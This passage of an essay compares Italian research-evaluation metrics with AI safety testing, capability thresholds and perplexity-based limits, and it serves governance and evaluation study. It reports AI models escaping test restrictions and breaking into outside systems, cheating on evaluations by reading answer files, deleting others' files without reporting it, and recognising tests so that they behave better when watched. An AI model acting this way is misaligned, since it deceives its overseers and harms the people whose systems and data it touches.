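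OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by outsiders. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage, and it keeps models in isolated computing environments during research. It had learned that rules about release alone were not enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that, in internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models escaped their restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

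These reviews tie test results to permission, but they resemble the 2020–2024 VQR more than the ASN thresholds. A safety case reviewer can weigh a test result against other evidence, as VQR reviewers could weigh citations. The difference is that ANVUR's reviewers did not work for the university whose articles they graded, although many were professors at other universities with an interest in the same fund.

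### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. The policy offers two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress:

*a* = progress in one year / progress expected in one year without significant help from AI

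The threshold is *a* = 2, or two years' progress in one. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), two other conditions must be met. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

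On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. One day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

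Benchmark scores reflect how fast progress was when a company's researchers built the model, so a company that waits for them may act too late. Using expectations avoids this delay, but outsiders can check a score more easily than a private forecast. ANVUR calculated ASN indicators from past publications, so the indicators were slower to reflect a scholar's current work, but nobody had to trust a prediction.

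Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more safety work but does not require a halt. The company plans to record critical AI-development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by its people and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It also aims to outperform the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes at finding weaknesses in its safeguards. The difference between 1.97 and 2 therefore determines which safety plans apply at Anthropic, whereas in the ASN it could have kept a scholar out of a professorship.

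Anthropic declared this threshold met, but that is weak evidence that it would obey a threshold that blocked a release. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose risks, and this disclosure did not commit Anthropic to stop anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down alone and that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI. But Anthropic has voluntarily pushed back its release schedule and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

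OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed a White House accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. These process commitments are voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give them legal force. That could require all six companies to follow the processes, but would not by itself block a model that did badly in an audit.

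### Proposals to let someone say no

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to slow the most advanced development. Most of these are duties to follow a process. But Amodei also suggests that the government should have the power to block training or releases, which would tie permission directly to test results.

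How closely that power would resemble the ASN depends on how officials would make decisions. If the law set a maximum score on a hacking test, the developer would be in much the same position as a scholar facing a citation threshold. Officials would act more like an ASN committee if they had to weigh all the evidence.

The speed limit, by contrast, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait would apparently be the same whether the model's safety results were excellent or poor, so it would not itself reward a better score. It would give people time to find problems, but it would also delay models that have none.

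Amodei would keep the existing rules on liability. He argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company that carelessly causes harm, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If passing a test protected a developer from lawsuits as well as letting it release the model, the developer would have far more to gain from a good score and less reason to look for dangers that the test missed. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, so a developer might have to satisfy several authorities.

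David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs but the many small companies adapting models for business customers cannot. If an assessment cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $10 billion and 50% at a start-up with annual revenue of $10 million.

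A revenue cutoff like the one in SB 53 would answer much of this objection. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same assessment costs 1% of revenue. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The more of these models a law covers, the stronger Sacks's objection becomes. His objection is also mainly to the cost of testing, which a company pays whatever the result, and not to blocking a model that has proved dangerous.

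Karpf (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei. Karpf objects to comparing outside evaluators at Anthropic to bank regulators, because bank regulators can rely on serious government penalties. The power to block a release would answer this objection, but without it evaluators could only advise.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different permission link on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

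*perplexity* = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of words, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, so lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity measures ability, not safety, so a well-behaved model and a dangerous one could have the same score. Under this proposal, a developer would need permission once its model crossed a perplexity threshold, and whether it got permission would depend on the quality of its safeguards. The ASN also combined a number with a judgement, but scholars wanted to cross its threshold because doing so brought them closer to a post. A developer that crosses a capability threshold has a more powerful product but also has to prove that it is safe.

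None of these proposals had become law by early December. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Paying for safety

The link between safety results and funding is mostly hypothetical for AI, since there is no well-documented case of a government paying leading AI developers more for better safety scores. Governments could do this, because they buy AI services, fund research and help pay for computing power. California's SB 53 provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but does not make access depend on safety results.

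Public contracts would be the easiest place to tie safety test results to permission or money. If an agency refused to buy any model that failed a test, passing would become a condition of permission, though only for that agency's purchases. To tie money to the results, the agency would have to vary the price with the score. Suppose it signs a $100 million contract and adds a bonus of up to $10 million, proportional to a safety score between 0 and 1. A developer that raises its score by 1%, from 0.70 to 0.707, earns an extra $70,000, or 0.07% of the contract. By comparison, a 1% better score in Italy's VQR was worth about 0.2% of the University of Verona's main grant.

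Copying the Italian formula more closely could do harm. If AI developers competed for a fixed sum, as universities do for the premium share, a company that published a good safety method would help its rivals take some of its money. Amodei's hope for a "Race to the Top" depends on companies adopting one another's safety methods. A bonus unaffected by rivals' scores would fit that better.

Insurers could also link money to test results by charging a developer less if its models did well. They would have good reason to choose informative tests, because they would pay for the accidents the tests failed to predict, whereas ANVUR loses no money if a VQR grade is wrong. But the premium would reflect only the harm that the policy covers, and the worst AI accidents could cost more than any insurer or developer could pay.

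For now, safety results affect developers' income mostly through release timing and customer trust. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A company with bills that large needs new models to sell, so a test that delays a release by a few weeks could easily cost it more than the $10 million bonus.

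## Which Italian distortions could recur among AI developers

Italian scholars and universities found several ways to raise their scores, and AI developers could find similar ones if test results began to decide what they may release or earn. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) draws comparisons with schools that teach to the test, programmers who pad their code when their productivity is measured in lines, and managers who put short-term sales first because their bonuses depend on revenue. Italian professors resemble AI developers more closely in one respect, because they often knew more about their own work than the people who judged it. This is still an analogy, so each parallel needs its own evidence from AI.

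Issues in Science and Technology also argues that AI is a special case because a model adapts directly to a test. This is true only if a developer trains the model on the test or something very like it. People at the company decide what goes into training, much as the chemist decides whether to add a reference.

### Tests that developers run on themselves

Self-citation was attractive because scholars could raise their indicators without anyone's help. A developer that tests its own model has similar control, because it picks the tools, instructions and number of attempts, and decides how carefully to check the answers. Most public safety data on AI models come from developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

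Checking for cheating can change a test result a great deal. Kouremetis (2026, *Every Model Cheats*) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answers from files belonging to the test system. Anthropic had earlier reported a pass rate near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the hacking benchmark Cybench without auditing for cheating.

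In a test of dangerous abilities, cheated passes make a model look more dangerous, which is the opposite of what a developer hoping to release it would prefer. This should therefore not be read as padding by Anthropic. Such a developer is instead tempted to correct only the errors that raise the score. Suppose a law bars any model that completes more than ten of 50 hacking tasks, and a model completes 13. The developer audits those 13, finds that the model cheated on four by looking up the answers, and reports nine. That correction is fair, because looking up an answer is not hacking. But the developer has no comparable reason to check the 37 failures for tasks that the model would have solved with a second attempt or a tool it lacked, so the reported score can be too low even if every correction is honest.

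Cheating can also be hard to distinguish from hacking. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes giving a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. Under the rules of the exercise it solved nothing, but the attempt is arguably better evidence of danger than a solved exercise. A developer that deleted cheated attempts from its results would also lose this evidence.

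These findings are direct evidence that self-run tests can be badly wrong and that the tester's choices matter. They are only suggestive evidence of what developers would do under pressure. Abramo and colleagues could compare self-citation before and after the ASN, but a similar comparison for AI would need a rule that attaches a fixed consequence to a safety score, and no law does that yet.

### Choosing which results count

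In the VQR, universities submit only a few works per researcher. AI developers can do something similar with versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of large developers could test several versions there privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

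Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. If the 27 versions have the same true score and each measured score is typically off by ten points, the highest will be about 20 points too high.

The site's operators replied that other developers were also free to submit more versions, and that testing before release helps developers find the version people prefer. This defence is reasonable only if the developer releases the version it tested. In that case, picking the best of 27 versions may give users a better product, and new votes after release will gradually reduce the effect of luck on the score. But Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the one people could download.

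This is direct evidence that developers select results when a ranking affects their reputation. But Chatbot Arena measures what people like, so it is only suggestive evidence about safety tests. A developer facing a limit on how often its model may cheat could likewise test many versions and report the one that happened to cheat least. This would improve safety only to the extent that the measured differences between versions were real rather than due to chance.

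Selection can also happen after an outside evaluator has seen the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence but kept the right to redact non-public information. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

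Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it would justify the same redactions whether the evidence was flattering or embarrassing, so readers can't tell which it was. Italian universities, by contrast, could not hide the papers they left out, because those papers were in a public database. Abramo and D'Angelo could therefore compare the VQR's rankings with universities' whole output.

A developer can also choose what to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports what share of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These are sensible things to publish, and Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering them. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Without such access, outsiders could not tell whether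 a measure the company had left out looked worse.

### Would perplexity survive as a limit?

OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable AI may become relies heavily on perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures prediction, so it should track general ability even when other tests have become too easy for the models.

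The measure is also fragile, because one bad prediction in a four-word text can double the perplexity even if the model predicts the other three words as well as before. If a model gives each correct word a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. If it gives one of the four words a probability of 1/32 instead, its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 2 × 2 × 32, which is 4.

Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a developer required to stay above a minimum perplexity would want its model's perplexity to look higher. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero. Such a model could still be extremely capable.

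Any auditor would notice a missing letter, but smaller changes could matter too. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. If a model gives one word in a hundred a probability of 1/1000 instead of 1/2, its loss rises by about 0.06. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased November model and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If those figures use the same scale, that rise would hide an improvement about twice as large as the difference between the two models.

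Even honest developers could disagree about the number. Models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Measuring per character would easily fix this if everyone used the same text, but for now they don't. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on its own codebase, which outsiders cannot use to repeat the test.

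Anthropic's chief science officer answered Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most easily checked is that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress came from the reinforcement learning that follows. Four older OpenAI models illustrate the gap, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number:

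| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so this example counts only against relying on loss alone.

Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to fake. Customers do not choose a model for its low loss, so a developer can make the figure look worse at almost no commercial cost. As 机器之心 explains, the developer could change how training winds down, or train partly for some goal other than predicting the next token, without weakening the finished model. Self-citation was similarly easy for the chemist, who needed only a minute to add a reference. Making a model look weak on a capability index is harder, because the developer has to weaken the product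 or lie about it.

A developer could lower an index score more easily by testing the model in a weaker configuration, with fewer tools or less time to think. Configurations already differ in the published comparison, where Anthropic scored its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the set-up available to the public. Outside testers would soon expose a released model's score if it was too low, but they could not do this for a model that only employees can use unless they were given access. The strongest models are often restricted in this way, so Kaplan wants outside evaluators inside the companies.

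Anthropic has a competitive interest in the argument, but Kaplan's preferred measure does not seem likely to favour the company. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the index and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, so unless the different configurations explain the gap, Anthropic would reach a limit based on the index first.

The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would steer research. Italian engineers moved from conference papers to journal articles, which the ASN counted. AI developers could instead move toward work the limit doesn't cover, by building smaller base models and training them much harder with reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this would be less safe, because a model trained hard on a badly designed reward learns to pursue a high score. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, four recent models with progressively stronger pretraining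 scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67.

Kaplan admits that four models from one company are weak evidence. The best-scoring model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, which may partly explain its score. Stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan predicts that the AI systems that do the monitoring will improve as well.

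The gap between loss and ability is well documented. The gaming is a prediction, since no developer has yet faced a limit on perplexity.

A measure can also stop working without anyone gaming it. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less, including some that advanced the frontier, because algorithms had improved. Anthropic was probably not trying to escape the rules, since 机器之心 reports that it has been asking legislators since June to lower the cutoff to 10²⁵. But less scrupulous developers can learn from the disclosure that they may be able to build a leading model below the cutoff.

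### When a score table decides

Italian evaluations usually combined metrics with human judgment, and critics feared that the metrics would outweigh the judgment. The evidence is mixed. ASN committees rejected many candidates who met the thresholds, but committees and VQR reviewers may still have relied heavily on the metrics.

Public tables of AI safety scores could have the same effect on officials. The security startup Gray Swan launched one in December 2026. For the cheating test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, AI agents carry out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example: an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The results vary enormously:

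| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This is valuable information for a buyer. No reasonable change to the scenarios would put Gemini 3.8 Flash level with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's models vary enough that a company's name is a poor guide to how any one of its models will score.

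If a government used the table to decide which agents companies may sell, with a limit of 5%, Claude Fable 5.2 would pass and Gemini 4 Neon would fail. But the score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and a model that always cheats in two scores 8%. A gap the size of the one between Fable and Neon could therefore come from a single scenario. An official could read the transcripts to find out which scenario it was, and whether the agent had taken a harmless shortcut or destroyed someone's work, but one with 78 model reports to get through might just look at the score, as a VQR reviewer with 430 articles might just look at the citations.

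A developer with limited time would also work on the test that decided its permission to deploy, even if a different weakness was more dangerous. For example, the same tracker measures how often an attacker can get help with biological weapons in a single attempt. These attempts succeeded in 2.9% of cases with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. The two models rank in the same order on both tests, but other models may not.

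Developers could respond to the limit by training their models to be honest about tasks in general, or by training them on imitations of the tracker's scenarios until they behaved well in those scenarios but not elsewhere. Gray Swan makes the second method harder by keeping its test items private, but a developer that knew the general design could still build something similar. A company that kept adjusting its training until the score fell might also end up with a model that recognises tests, without anyone having planned it.

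All this is speculation about incentives. No government uses the tracker to make decisions, so the only evidence that its numbers would replace judgement is Italy's experience, which is mixed.

### The case for a target

Italy's weakest universities improved most after performance funding arrived, and at least some of that improvement was probably real. Italy is therefore a poor example of the popular form of Goodhart's law, which suggests that making a measure a target always ruins it.

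A target for reducing cheating by AI models could do more good than a target for citations, because it is closer to what people want from the model. An extra citation is at best a sign of useful research, whereas an agent that stops deleting other people's files is better behaved, whatever the developer's motive.

This holds only if developers can reduce cheating by changing how they train. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave some reason to doubt that safety tests measure anything separate from general ability. It found that scores on many of the safety benchmarks of the time correlated closely with models' overall capability, so a developer could present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety. Later results on cheating are more encouraging. AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, but that more capable models did not cheat consistently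 more or less. The institute concludes that training methods shape the behaviour substantially. Its rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some. Anthropic's misalignment scores improved with each stronger model, which fits the pattern in *Safetywashing* better, so the problem remains for some tests.

Kouremetis's study came close to testing how consequences affect cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, four cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. The warning was addressed to models, and companies may respond differently. Still, Italy's evaluations had roughly the same result,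 with better conduct alongside new ways to misbehave.

Whether a developer makes its model safer or games the test depends largely on which costs less. Suppose that it can get below a cheating limit by honest retraining for $20 million, or by teaching the model to recognise the test for $2 million. If exposure would cost the company $300 million and outside testers have a 10% chance of catching it, gaming has an expected cost of $32 million, so honest retraining is cheaper. With the same measure but weaker checking that has only a 5% chance of catching it, gaming has an expected cost of $17 million and becomes the cheaper option. Detection was the weak point in Italy, where hardly anyone could prove that a self-citation was padding.

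Some critics of perplexity support it anyway for the same reason. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the most blatant gaming and the rules to improve over time, provided that competent auditors can read the training code and data. They also think perplexity is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. Davidmanheim likewise thinks it is harder to game than most alternatives, although a developer could easily game it by sabotaging its own results on a given dataset. Both think a limit that covers only pretraining is insufficient.

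Gray Swan's table may eventually provide better evidence than any of these arguments. Developers trained the models in it before the tracker launched, so its first results are a reasonable baseline. If cheating rates later fall in the table but not in other testers' results or in everyday use, developers have probably optimized for the test. If rates fall in all three, the target has succeeded in reducing cheating.

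## Where the comparison with AI developers breaks down

The VQR measures how good a university's papers are on average, so a few terrible papers hardly affect its score. For the most serious AI risks, the average matters less than whether the model ever does something disastrous. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon 999 times and helps the thousandth time has an excellent average, but it may be too dangerous to release.

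### Counting rare failures

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

*p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most 0.1% of the time. In a million uses, that still allows about 1,000 failures. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials is a shortcut known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests:

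| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A model that fails on 0.1% of requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is also too few to rule out a 0.1% failure rate. About the same number of papers is more than enough for the VQR, because the typical random error in a university's average is then only 0.006.

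A small amount of gaming is also more valuable when failures are rare. Changing the score of one paper in 2,500 can move a university's average by at most 0.0004. If a law required 3,000 trials without a failure, deleting a single failure could turn a refusal into permission. A developer could also keep testing new versions until one passed. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing this test by luck. If a developer tested 27 such versions, as many as Meta tried on Chatbot Arena, the chance that at least one passed would be 75%.

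A method from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) solves part of this problem. As testing goes on, it recalculates an upper limit on the chance of a failure that nobody has seen. Testers stop once the limit is low enough, and the guarantee holds whenever they stop, so a developer gains nothing by stopping at a lucky moment. But the method alone would not catch a developer that started again with another version and reported only the successful test.

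The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 prompts come in families of ten similar ones, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 3,000 prompts then count as about 1,600 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%. A developer could make a test look more thorough by adding near-copies of prompts its model already handles well, which is about as easy as adding a self-citation.

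Published results often leave out what readers need to make these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2, which produced a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% without the number of trials does not establish that there were no failures, since the developer may have rounded.

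Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trained a program to predict which situations would make a system fail and tested those first. In its experiments, random testing needed 198 and 3,100 times as many trials to find failures. A skilled team that adapts its attacks to a model's answers can also provide strong evidence. Suppose such a team gets a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to get one from a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence about a harm that occurs in 0.1% of answers.

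Common failures are much easier to measure than rare ones, since 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. The cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker, most of them well above 1%, are averages much like VQR scores, so a small amount of gaming would distort them only slightly. Italy's experience is therefore a better guide to tests of everyday misbehaviour than to tests for catastrophes, where a single hidden result could matter far more.

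### Trying to score low

A developer wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and a low score is easier to get than the high indicators that scholars needed for the ASN. A chemist, for example, could have lowered their h-index by leaving papers off the list.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a model's score. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance*, Anthropic gave its model 30 attempts at each challenge in one test, while Google allowed between 5 and 30 depending on the challenge's complexity. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it will solve about 79% of such challenges in 30 attempts but only 23% in five. A developer facing a limit on hacking ability could choose five attempts and justify the choice as saving money.

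A model that completes a hacking task has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may have had poor tools or too little time from the testers. Kaur suggests a positive control, running the same test on a model known to have the ability. If that model also scores low, a low score for the new model means little. The control makes careless testing easy to spot, and an official could require it without seeing how the new model works.

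Developers also want customers to know how capable their models are. If a model leads public tests of programming but fails simple hacking tasks, an official has good reason to question the result. Scholars had no comparable reason to reveal that their citation counts were too high. Still, a developer's advertising would reveal little about abilities that matter for safety but not for sales, such as knowledge of rare pathogens.

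Tests of behaviour are closer to the Italian case, because a developer has to make its model look honest or careful, and the easiest way to do that may be to make it actually honest or careful. For tests of dangerous abilities, the problem is probably worse than the Italian case suggests.

### Models that recognise a test

A chemist can respond to the VQR, but the chemist's paper stays the same whoever reads it, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which over 100 experts helped prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Tests could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release.

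Suppose a model fails in 0.5% of real uses but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate during testing is then 0.05%. It has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with less than one in a million for a model that fails just as often in real use but never recognises a test. More trials would eventually reveal some failures, but the measured rate would still be about a tenth of the real one. If the model recognised every test, even three million trials would reveal no failures.

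A positive control may not help either, since the control model might not recognise the test and so show its ability, while the new model hides its own. Kaur therefore warns that a positive control can make a clean result look more convincing than it is.

Testers have one advantage over ANVUR because they can copy the model. They can give one copy a request that looks like a test and another the same request with the signs of testing removed. Nobody could rerun a chemist's career without the ASN to see how many fewer references the chemist would include. But if the model also detects the disguised test, its behaviour will wrongly appear consistent.

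Gaming Italy's research evaluations required a scholar or university to decide how to respond to the rules. An AI test result may be misleading even if the developer made no such decision, so punishing dishonest companies would not be enough to prevent misleading results.

### Thousands of scholars, a handful of developers

Abramo and colleagues could detect a 9.5% rise in self-citation because they followed 15,037 professors. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of subjects, so if they had followed only five AI developers that varied as much as the professors did, the random error would have been about 55 times larger, and they couldn't have distinguished the rise from chance.

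Five is a realistic number of companies for researchers to observe. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the joint exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Researchers could observe more models than companies, but models from one developer share its staff, methods and incentives, so they would be poor substitutes for independent cases.

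An evaluator can examine five companies much more closely than ANVUR could examine tens of thousands of scholars. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Assessing five developers this closely would take less than three years of work, while assessing each of the 39,583 people in the first ASN round would take more than 20,000.

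A close study can also show why something happened, which Italy's citation data could not. An evaluator with access to a developer's records might find the discussion in which staff decided to reduce the number of attempts, or establish that nobody had thought about the number.

ANVUR could count a researcher's citations without that researcher's permission, but an evaluator that studies only a few AI companies depends on their goodwill. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

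The small number of developers helps a regulator if it can demand access, but is a disadvantage if it has to ask for it.

### Who holds the evidence

Researchers could study Italy's citations without the government's permission because the data were in commercial databases. But AI developers own the most important data about AI development and can also decide what outside evaluators may publish.

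In METR's assessment of Anthropic, most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate 1.3 or three times the earlier one would not have surprised them. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considered this estimate very uncertain.

Some of the evidence is public. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration more strongly than a doubling.

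Anthropic redacted much of the rest of the case, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it also removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the continuing speed-up. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra thinks, based on the public report, that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Another reader could reasonably be less sure, and neither can settle the question without the missing data.

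Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there is no reason to assume the result would have embarrassed the company. But a regulator relying on voluntary access could not have finished the check.

#### The August risk report

An earlier document from Anthropic shows more directly how private evidence can change the meaning of a public result. In August, the company told the public that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

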